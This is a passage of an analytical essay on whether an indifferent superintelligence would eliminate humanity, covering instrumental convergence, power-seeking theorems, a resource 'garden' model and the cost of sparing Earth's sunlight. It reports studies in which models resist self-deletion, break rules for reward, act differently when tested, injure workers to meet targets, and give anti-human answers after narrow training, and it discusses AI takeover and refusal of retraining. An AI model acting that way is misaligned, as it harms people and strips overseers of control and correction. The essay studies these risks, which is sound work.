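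Evolution selected for reproduction, and people do care about having and raising children. Many people who use contraception love the children they have, and some couples go through years of fertility treatment. If training worked about as well as evolution did, a superintelligence might care about something close to human goods. But values that are only close to ours may not give it a reason to keep humans alive. For example, a superintelligence that valued the sound of human gratitude could satisfy that value with a recording.

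MIRI grants that training is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both first find simple solutions that are just good enough, then build on them. This restates Bostrom's claim about simple goals in a form that applies to language models. Wanting high ratings might be a simpler solution than wanting patients to be well in every way that matters to them, and training might find it first. Nobody has shown which is simpler for a system that already has both concepts.

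### The case for optimism

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that the way a language model produces text builds in human values. The model writes a few words at a time, choosing continuations that are likely given what came before. Because authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable, acceptable continuations are usually the likely ones. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will call it wrong or evil, and is practically certain not to call it a type of motor sport. If someone asks it to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, each step of its plan will resemble a sensible step in human writing, so the plan will not include feeding people into the machines.

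These values also restrain one another, because a plan that is extreme by one standard usually looks bad by several others. According to the paper, they do not reduce to a single utility function, a formula that scores every outcome with one number for the system to maximise. Similarly, people want cake when they are hungry but a smaller waist when they are not.

This is a good reason to doubt that a language model would turn into the paperclip maker by accident. But the paper is too confident when it puts the chance of the murderous factory plan at zero. It says models have "acquired preferences" that the context calls up, and a different context can call up different ones. In the middle of a thriller, for example, the villain's next line is likely to be cruel. Training on rewards also changes which continuations are likely, and Rendall and colleagues point to AIs that have knowingly broken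 rules in pursuit of reward.

The paper concedes that developers could force a model to maximise one quantity, and that this would invite the fate of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. It argues that such a machine would be too stupid to be dangerous, because without human values to tell it which options were relevant, it would have to consider an impossible number of them. A game of chess, for example, allows about 30⁶⁰ sequences of moves. Yet chess programs that pursue only winning beat the best human players without examining all those sequences, because they have ways to pick out moves that are likely to help them win. The real world is far messier than chess, so a single goal may be a greater handicap there, but the argument does not show that the handicap would stop the machine from being dangerous.

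If a superintelligence grew out of a language model, it would probably start with a jumble of inherited preferences, and it would be surprising if none of them gave human goods any weight. Such a machine seems less likely to be completely indifferent than one with a hand-written goal, and more likely to care slightly about human goods or to care about something that only resembles them.

### Asking models to choose

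Researchers have tried to find out what present models value by making them choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which each model would prefer, and repeated the questions with the order swapped. Then they gave every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the chance of a model preferring x to y would be

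P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ turns the gap between the two values into a probability. If the values are equal, the chance is one half, and it approaches certainty as the gap grows. When one set of values predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1 per cent of the time. In more than 60 per cent of cases where they could answer freely, they named the option they had ranked highest.

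These preferences were mixed. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which AIs gained power by force, but they were also more opposed to having their own values changed. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American and would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this rate from curves fitted to many choices, and the model might deny the preference if asked directly. The rate is disturbing, but it implies that the model gives human lives some weight, since a model indifferent to them would have no rate at which to trade them.

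Ajayi and colleagues doubted that these preferences were as coherent as they looked. Philosophers often point out that it is easy to fit values to a fixed list of choices, so the researchers tested whether the preferences extended sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For an outcome about saving a species, for instance, the versions might range from feeble to complete protection. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. A model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improves.

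When a ladder was compared with a given rival, the results passed this test only 59.5 per cent of the time across 16 model set-ups. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with time to reason, passed 80.1 per cent of the time. Larger models were not reliably better, though reasoning helped every version of GPT-5.4. The models understood the ladders themselves, picking the better of two rungs about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly. The test is strict, since one small dip fails the whole ladder, and most results did rise overall. The results suggest that models have consistent general preferences but not the precise ranking that a utility function describes.

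The models' preferences were most consistent on questions of life and species. When the models had time to reason, 89 per cent of results in that category passed the consistency test, compared with 39 per cent for personal freedom. These figures measure how consistent the preferences are, not how strong. Still, if the pattern lasted, a future system might protect people's lives more reliably than their freedom.

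Models' answers also vary with the wording of a question. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that asking about the same moral choice in several phrasings exposed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would hide. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), pressure shifted models' priorities from pleasure and exploration towards security and achieving goals. The shifts were limited, but unwelcome to anyone who hopes that machines will value play.

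### Whether preferences motivate

Even a consistent preference may not be a goal. A person can sincerely prefer that a distant war should end and never do anything about it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They estimated how much each of seven models valued different outcomes, and these estimates predicted about 94 per cent of new choices. They then had each model write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges compared the work without knowing which kind of outcome was at stake.

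Work the models did for an outcome they preferred won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. They could do better, since work they wrote after being asked directly to try hard won 76.8 per cent. The preferences therefore seem to have had no influence on effort, and it would be a mistake to call them final goals.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the models had learned to do a job equally well whoever benefits, as a good translator does even for a charity she likes less. The same experiment also gives weak evidence that consequences could matter to the models. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no sponsor. They may have been holding back, though the mention of harm might simply have made their writing worse.

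Training on a narrow task can change a model's attitude to people far more than the task's content would suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure computer code without warning them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. Training on examples in which users had asked for insecure code for a class did not have this effect.

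One explanation is that the model learned to play the kind of character who betrays users and who also says sinister things about humanity. If so, the traits of an inherited character come together, and training a model to be considerate in one area may make it more considerate in others. The experiment shows how easily training can bring out the wrong set of traits. It does not show that enslaving anyone was a final goal of the model, since the model only answered questions.

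### Choosing between a goal and people

A more direct test is to give a model a job that it can do better by hurting someone. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts models in charge of farms, hospitals, banks and other organisations. In one scenario, a model with the goal of maximising crop yields must choose between a method that meets its target but injures some workers and a safe method that falls short. The scenarios add pressure with details such as competitors already using the harmful method. In a control set, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would choose it.

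| Model | Chose the safe option when people would be harmed | Chose the goal when only objects would be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

When Simhi and colleagues asked the models about harm, they identified it about as well as people did. The harmful choices some models made therefore came from giving human welfare too little weight, rather than from failing to identify the harm. Some models did much worse when the prompt stressed the importance of the goal.

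Even so, Qwen-3-8B was probably not strictly indifferent. Every model chose the safe option more often when the harm would affect more people, which an indifferent manager would have no reason to do. Claude Sonnet 4's score is less reassuring because the model usually gave up its goal to protect furniture too. It may have avoided anything described as damage, whether or not a person would suffer. These models are also several generations old, and choosing between two written options is very different from running a farm.

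More recent work shows models acting for the sake of others, though not always humans. In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent resisted deleting itself and its memory in 10 per cent of trials, but in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that five models often behaved as if the welfare of other AIs mattered, for example by supporting one that expressed distress. Two of the five showed more regard for AIs of their own model family. A superintelligence with the same habits might care a good deal about welfare and still favour its own kind over humans.

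### From present models to a superintelligence

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of a system's goals if a system with different goals would behave about as well. Suppose a model seems equally likely to care about people or to seek only approval. A model that cares would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time. One that seeks approval would pass 90 per cent of the time, because it can usually tell that someone is watching. A pass therefore raises the probability that the model cares about people from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

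Now suppose the test is so realistic that an approval-seeking model often thinks nobody will find out, and passes only half the time. A pass then raises the chance that the model cares to about 66 per cent, and a failure lowers it to about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can learn more from hidden tests than from obvious ones, and more from a failure than from a pass. Rendall and colleagues report that leading systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so many present tests may be closer to the obvious kind.

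A superintelligence would also have options that no present model has. A cashier who has never stolen from a till may be honest, but her record is a poor guide to what she would do with absolute power over the country. If a machine could make itself impossible to switch off, human approval would no longer be a reason to behave well. Its training may also be different, with more rewards for long projects and less influence from human text. Its jumble of preferences might change as it reflected on them.

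Present behaviour is still some evidence of what a superintelligence would value. If developers build superintelligence by extending current methods, the habits those methods produce now are a better guide than guesses about every mind that could exist. Today's systems also help build their successors, and one that cared about people might help keep that concern in the next. The tests show that training on human text does not reliably produce either kindness or indifference. Some models will injure workers to meet a target, but the same models become more careful as the number of victims grows.

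Looking inside models might eventually tell researchers more than observing their behavior. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to read a model's preferences from its internal activity, and these worked better on larger models. But finding a preference ranking inside a model does not show that the ranking drives its behavior. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested had orderly rankings that made no difference to their work. To know whether a superintelligence had human goods among its final goals, its developers would need to find what drives its behavior before it was powerful enough for a mistake to be irreversible.

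## How indifference could lead to the elimination of humans

If developers get it wrong and build a superintelligence that is indifferent to human goods, it might still leave people alone, just as a stamp collector who doesn't care about gravel leaves nearly all of it where it is. Indifference becomes dangerous only if the superintelligence's goals give it a reason to take resources that people need to live. Bostrom argued that an extremely wide range of final goals would.

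### What almost every goal needs

Bostrom's reason is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He credited Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 about the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies they would have unless someone deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good instrumental reasons to do something, such as filling in a tax return, without any urge to do it.

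Bostrom listed five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can make more of them if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers didn't give it survival as a goal. It also has a reason to keep its goal, since it will make more paperclips if it still has that goal next year. Bostrom thought that for software, keeping the goal could matter more than survival, because a program that has copied itself loses little if one copy is deleted, provided the others have the same goal.

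Intelligence and technology are useful to nearly every agent, but only up to a point. Once the larva of the sea squirt has attached itself to a suitable rock, it digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. A new technology can also help one agent and ruin another, as mechanised looms ruined the handloom weavers who opposed them. Bostrom expected extra intelligence to be most useful to an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since that agent might shape the whole future.

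These arguments don't let anyone predict a superintelligence's exact plans. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) compared the situation to playing chess against a far stronger program, where you can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make.

### Why a modest goal may still need a lot

Bostrom thought it "entirely unwarranted" to expect a superintelligence to stop gathering resources once it had enough computers to run its own mind, even if, unlike the many people who gather wealth for status, it had nobody to impress. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and defences. Gathering more matter and energy would also take little effort. Once it had launched one probe that could copy itself, the probe's descendants could gradually settle much of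 the observable universe, so even a slight benefit would justify the launch. Impatience would make no difference, because an impatient agent would care less about distant drawbacks as well as distant benefits.

A superintelligence that cared only about what happens on its home planet could still use the material of other planets to build computers that work out better ways to run its own, and to surround it with ever stronger defences. Each addition would help less than the one before, but would also take fewer resources. The superintelligence's indifference to those other planets would not protect any people living on them.

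Bostrom's most extreme case is an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be perfectly sure that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it uses more resources to check. Suppose it starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having made a mistake, and each round of tests cuts that chance to a tenth. The first round raises its chance of success by 0.0009, the second by 0.00009, and so on, with the gains shrinking but never reaching zero. If testing uses up nothing the agent values, another round is always worth doing, and so is mining the materials for the test equipment.

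The agent would keep going only if continuing sacrificed nothing it valued. A slight preference for finishing, or a slight concern for people, would soon make it stop. If it valued humanity's survival a millionth as much as success with its paperclips, it would refuse to destroy humanity for a fourth round, which would add only 0.0000009. It would still destroy humanity for any of the first three rounds. So when an agent's goal is limited, even a tiny concern for people can determine whether they survive.

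### Three routes to human death

An agent that doesn't hate people might still kill them because they threaten it, because it can use them, or because they live where it is working.

Bostrom wrote that an agent with a goal such as calculating pi would often have a reason to eliminate threats to itself and its goals. People could switch the machine off, retrain it, or build a rival superintelligence with a different goal. The machine could kill them to prevent this, but it could instead disarm them or guard its power supply. People become less of a threat as the machine grows stronger, so the danger that it kills them for this reason is greatest while it is strong enough to defeat them but not yet strong enough to ignore them.

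People might also be useful to a superintelligence. In the footnote mentioned earlier, Bostrom wrote that they might be threats but that "they certainly constitute physical resources". Taken literally, this is the least convincing reason to kill people, because a human body is mostly water, with some carbon and small amounts of many other substances, all of which are more plentiful elsewhere. Living bodies could be more valuable than their atoms, however. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once.

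A superintelligence could kill people through its industry without targeting them. It might cover farmland with solar panels, or run so many machines that their waste heat makes the planet too hot for humans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recalled a speculation by Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

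This last route is the most plausible because it doesn't require people to be dangerous or useful, only to be in the way, like the birds in the tree where the builder's foundations will go. It is also the hardest to escape, because people can't stop needing food and a tolerable climate, even if they make themselves harmless and their bodies are never worth recycling.

Every route to elimination also requires that people be unable to stop it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found that those who expect extinction generally expect humans to lose control first. Some imagine a system that had seemed cooperative suddenly taking over, while others imagine people gradually handing over control of the economy and politics until they can't take it back.

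### Whether different needs would reduce conflict

A superintelligence could come into conflict with humans over resources even if its needs were very different from theirs. Machines don't eat, and they have no use for houses or schools. But a trout farmer and the owner of a data centre also want different things, and they can come into conflict if both need the same river. Similarly, a superintelligence and a human family might share no final goals and still both need the sunlight that falls on the same field.

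Sharing final goals can make conflict less likely. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and each is so meek that they would go along with whatever anyone else suggested. Each therefore has complete power over the order, and nobody loses by it. People have reason to fight over power when they want different toppings and won't give way. The most dangerous combination is therefore different final goals pursued through the same means, which is what Bostrom predicted.

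Differences between machines' needs and ours would help protect humans if they led machines to use different places. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conceded that a superintelligence might find it easier to cool its computers in space and to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt. But a machine that builds in the asteroid belt can build on Earth too. It would leave Earth alone only if the drawbacks of using it outweighed the gains, which depends on how large the gains would be.

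Sharing the same needs also gives people some protection from one another, which they take for granted and would not have from a machine. The directors of a polluting factory, or their children, breathe the same air as everyone else, so they have some reason to keep it clean. A machine does not breathe, and because oxygen corrodes metal, it might prefer an atmosphere without any.

### The garden and the regions model

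Suppose an agent wants only paperclips and needs one unit of energy to make each. It has 5 units, and there is a garden nearby. If it leaves the garden alone, it makes 5 paperclips. Stripping the garden uses 1 unit and yields 3, so the agent would then have 5 − 1 + 3 = 7 units and make 7 paperclips. The agent has nothing against the garden, but it strips it because this lets it make more paperclips.

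Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a general version of this. They divided the universe into n regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The action may change the region, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent picks whichever feasible plan gives the highest total score, which is the sum of the scores it gives to the regions' final states:

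U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

An agent is indifferent to a region if that region adds the same amount to the total whatever state it ends up in.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that such an agent will always take resources from the region if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to start taking them using only resources that its plan for the other regions leaves free. The region must return what the agent puts in, plus any extra that plan needs. And the plan must achieve more than the agent could achieve by taking nothing from the region. In the garden example, the agent can spare 1 unit at the start, gets it back plus 2 more, and makes 7 paperclips instead of 5.

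They also covered agents that care about the region to a limited extent. These agents still take resources from it if what they gain elsewhere is greater than the most they could lose by changing it. Small changes to the example give these results:

| Change to the example | Value if it spares the garden | Value if it strips the garden | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | Strips it |
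| Stripping costs 3 units | 5 | 5 | Either |
| The agent starts with 5,000 units | 5,000 | 5,002 | Strips it |
| It values the garden as much as 1 paperclip | 6 | 7 | Strips it |
| It values the garden as much as 3 paperclips | 8 | 7 | Spares it |
| It wants only 5 paperclips | 5 | 5 | Either |

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would strip Earth to make just 2 more, even if its resources had already grown a thousandfold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave this reply to people who expect a superintelligence to ignore Earth because there is so much energy elsewhere. An agent that wants only 5 paperclips, and is certain it has made them, has no use for Earth. If it had doubts, it might strip Earth for resources to test whether it had made all 5.

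The theorem establishes only that the agent takes something, which could be very little. To illustrate how much it might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits, each a 0, a 1 or a useless X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn any 0 or 1, which gives it a unit of energy and leaves an X, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, and the regions it cares about have enough 0s to change, it burns every bit in the people's region, or all but one.

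If the agent does care about that region, it turns the 0s into 1s or burns them, regardless of what the inhabitants would have preferred. An agent could therefore care about what happens on Earth without caring about human goods.

The model's agent foresees the results of every action and can act in all the regions at once. A real agent might be so busy with richer regions that it leaves the garden alone for a long time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that they had not modelled agents with limited abilities or properly accounted for rivals competing for the same resources.

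Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepted that an AI with no concern for humanity would not treat humans well, but found this unsurprising. He compared it to his own little concern for the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. His objections concern agents that do care. The model's designers could give the human region a high score, and the agent would then move resources into it. They could also have the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's value by γ². If γ is ½ for stripping the garden and 1 for sparing it, stripping is worth 7 × ¼ = 1.75 and sparing it is worth 5.

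This might work if designers could reliably give a superintelligence such a rule and trust its estimates of γ, but then the agent would no longer be indifferent to what people think. So Thorstad and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether developers are likely to build an indifferent agent, and hardly disagree about what such an agent would do.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to show that most goals, including ones nobody has thought of, favour power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a clear account of their theorems. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Its power in state s measures how well it could do from there, averaged over the different rewards it might turn out to care about:

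Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values later rewards. V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which is subtracted because power concerns only the future.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state which leaves more options open usually gives more power, and that moving towards it is usually the best choice. Suppose an agent will end up in one of ten states and stay there for good, and one of the ten is being switched off. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, being switched off gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the shuffles, so in the other nine tenths the agent does better by staying on.

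Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents which value the future highly tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Of their claims, this one would matter most to people. Thorstad pointed out that an agent can have power in their sense, meaning a good chance of getting what it wants, while wanting only to save whales.

He also considered replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so the same theorem implies that most agents would go there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. But agents might not go there, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, and in that case the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do.

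Thorstad's most important objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He would rob her if someone swapped the values he gives to those two outcomes, but he was never likely to turn out that way. He also wouldn't become more likely to harm her if there were a hundred more ways to do it. Similarly, a trained machine's goals depend on its training, not on how many goals it could have had.

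This is a good objection to anyone who uses the theorems to predict what real systems will do. It doesn't affect the garden argument, which starts with a particular indifferent agent and works out its best plan. The same is true of another of Thorstad's examples. He could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An indifferent agent doesn't value any of these for their own sake, so only the risk of getting caught would stop it.

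Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly suggested that AIs might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. They noted that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people abroad. This is a reason for hope if a superintelligence cares at least slightly about people.

### Agents with random goals

If nobody has any idea what a superintelligence wants, one can treat its desires as randomly chosen and ask what it would probably do. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow did this in *Instrumental Divergence* and found much less convergence than Bostrom had. He distinguished between something being useful to an agent and the agent being likely to pursue it, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because trying would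 take too much of his time and might not work. Likewise, resources could be useful to a superintelligence without being worth the effort of getting them.

Gallow proved that an agent with random desires, making a single choice between two actions, is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one brings it more resources. But he also found that such agents lean towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping their desires, and towards having more choices later. For example, suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first day's prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so the agent will probably wait.

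An agent biased towards having more choices later may still risk its own survival. If it could keep making choices only by playing Russian roulette, while the safe option ended the game, this bias would favour pulling the trigger. Gallow also thought that a world without people might offer fewer choices, because other agents force one to make decisions. He concluded that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

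But Gallow's agents are hardly ever indifferent to people. He drew a separate random value for every way the world could turn out, so a typical agent would care whether humanity survived and would be as likely to want it to survive as not. Bostrom's pi calculator values every possible world only by the digits of pi calculated in it, so we can learn little about such a machine from Gallow's even odds. Today's language models have a jumble of preferences and don't closely resemble either kind of agent.

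Tarsney defended a limited version of convergence. He defined power as the outcomes an agent can bring about and the probabilities with which it can do so. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually has this advantage over death, because a living agent can nearly always produce the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing.

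Most real choices involve giving something up, however, and then which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent and leaves the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should choose the first position, which raises its chance of a good outcome from about 92 per cent to 100. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from about 11 per cent to 25.

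This problem doesn't arise for an agent that could gain almost total control, since it could then bring about nearly any outcome, including the one it most prefers. Tarsney concluded that such power would tempt most agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. In a world of many competing agents, where none could gain such control, the thesis might predict very little. It is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that could gain almost total control, which would also be the hardest to stop.

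### Whether the machine would keep its goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raised a separate objection to Bostrom's second convergent goal in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argued that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. Suppose a woman is saving for a house, loses interest in it, and spends the money on a boat. She saved for the house while she wanted it and bought the boat once she wanted that instead, so she never acted against a goal she still had. Keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but on this view instrumental rationality doesn't require the agent to keep it.

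The argument is persuasive for goals that fade by themselves. But if someone offers the woman a pill that will make her lose interest in houses, she has to decide while she still wants one, and she can foresee that she won't get one if she takes the pill. A superintelligence would be in the same position if its operators proposed to retrain it. It would have a reason to refuse if it cared how many paperclips there will be next year, but not if it cared only about the present moment.

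In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reader thought people would probably build machines that judge the future by their present values. The reader said that humans roughly do this, and that nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't.

If Southan and colleagues are right, people have somewhat less reason to fear that a machine would fight to protect its goals. They would still have to worry about a machine that wanted paperclips, because it would have a reason to strip the garden for as long as it had that goal.

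### Rivals and costs

Bostrom attached conditions to the thesis. He predicted unlimited expansion for a singleton that can gather resources easily. An agent without the necessary technology might find that gathering more resources was not worth the effort. So might an agent with equally powerful rivals, particularly if they had already claimed everything within reach. Bostrom added that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands.

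These conditions could lead an indifferent machine to treat people well for years. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected it to trade with them as long as it gained more from trade than from force. People might arrange things so that promoting human welfare was the best way for it to calculate pi. But if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, Bostrom wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Better technology would make this more likely over time, by making it easier to take what people have.

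## What it would cost a superintelligence to spare humanity

Better technology would also reduce what a superintelligence would give up by sparing people. A superintelligence that could mine asteroids and settle other galaxies would need Earth far less than one that was stuck here, and humans use almost nothing of what it could reach. Sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of its resources, which is why many people expect it to leave humanity alone. But this protects people only if the superintelligence gives them some weight.

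### Earth's share of the sunlight

Suppose a superintelligence wants all the Sun's energy and surrounds the Sun with a shell of orbiting solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Earth would freeze in the dark unless the superintelligence left a gap in the shell.

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres. By the time sunlight gets this far, it has spread over a sphere with a radius d of about 150 million kilometres. Earth's share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

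πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, a 2024 essay by Yudkowsky, compared sparing Earth's sunlight to a $77 gift from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault had about $170 billion, and $77 is the same share of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's output. He could easily send a stranger $77, but the stranger shouldn't count on it. Yudkowsky thought that whether Arnault would give the money depended almost entirely on whether he wanted to, and very little on his wealth. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more ways than that to spend $77.

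Some readers thought the comparison unfair. One noted in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, an online discussion of the essay, that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times the share Earth would need. Another suggested a better comparison. Suppose you own a company that earns you $77 a year. Arnault seizes it and builds it into one that earns $170 billion, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree.

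This version is fairer, because Earth already has its sunlight and people would only be asking to keep it. But it relies on Arnault's decency, and an indifferent superintelligence has none. Yudkowsky argued only that the size of the solar system doesn't by itself make people safe, and he was right.

The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is too low for a simple shell, because Earth moves. A gap that stayed in one place would light Earth for only a few minutes a year. A fixed gap would have to be a band as wide as Earth that ran all the way round the shell, following Earth's orbit. Its share of the sphere is

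(2πd × 2r) ÷ 4πd² = r ÷ d ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻⁵

or about 4 parts in 100,000. On Arnault's fortune that comes to about $7 million. The superintelligence could avoid most of this cost by having each collector turn edge-on as Earth passed behind it. Both calculations treat the Sun as a point. It is really about a hundred times as wide as Earth, so a shell close to the Sun would need a wider gap, though other collectors further out could catch the light that missed Earth.

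The shell would also heat Earth. One reader in the same discussion pointed out that the collectors would give off infrared radiation, which might bring Earth about as much energy as the sunlight coming through the gap. Doubling the energy that reaches Earth would warm it by roughly 50°C, so the superintelligence would have to send the heat elsewhere or shield the planet.

Nobody knows how soon anything could build such a shell. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, urged people to think harder about what building one would take. But people could die long before the shell was finished if factories on Earth overheated the planet.

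### The cost of waiting

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that an indifferent machine with the whole Sun at its disposal might still take the biosphere, because it could use both. The machine could burn plants and animals for energy to finish its space probes sooner. The probes would then reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise have carried out of reach.

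Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should put numbers on this. Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thought the climate damage from rapid industrialisation mattered much more than the shell or the energy in the biosphere. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to build more slowly at first, and he guessed this would delay it by "more like a month than a year".

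Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives figures for converting that delay into a share of resources. A civilisation that left Earth today at close to the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. Each year it waits, about three of them become permanently unreachable, and the volume it can reach shrinks by about one part in five billion. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

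It also loses a quarter of a galaxy, or perhaps 25 billion stars. Ord called losses on this scale "beyond normal comprehension" but argued that for most purposes the proportion matters more. He wrote that waiting a year would be worth it if it made a civilisation's spacecraft faster by even one part in five billion. It matters a great deal whether a superintelligence would also think in proportions.

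### Weight against cost

Let c be the share of its resources that an agent gives up by sparing humanity. Let w be the weight it puts on human survival, measured as a fraction of the value of everything it could do with all its resources. If the agent takes what people need, it gets a total value of 1. If it spares them, it gets 1 − c from its other projects, plus w because people survive. Assuming that twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, it spares them when

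1 − c + w > 1, which means w > c.

If a superintelligence gave sparing humanity a weight of one in a million, that would be a thousand times the weight needed to justify a loss of one in a billion. If it gave humanity no weight, it would not accept even the smallest loss, like the agent that strips a garden to make two more paperclips when it already has thousands.

| What sparing humanity gives up | Share of resources | Agent with a weight of zero | Agent with a weight of one in a million |
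|---|---|---|---|
| A month's delay in settling the universe | 1 in 60 billion | Doesn't spare them | Spares them |
| A year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | Doesn't spare them | Spares them |
| A gap in the shell that follows Earth | 4.5 in 10 billion of the Sun's output | Doesn't spare them | Spares them |
| A fixed gap round the whole shell | 4 in 100,000 of the Sun's output | Doesn't spare them | Doesn't spare them |
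| A million years' delay | 1 in 5,000 | Doesn't spare them | Doesn't spare them |

The two rows about gaps apply to an agent that has only the Sun. On Ord's figures, an agent that could reach other galaxies would have access to stars that give out about 10²⁰ times as much power as the Sun. The Sun's whole output would be a negligible part of that, so the agent could easily do without the power lost through even the fixed gap.

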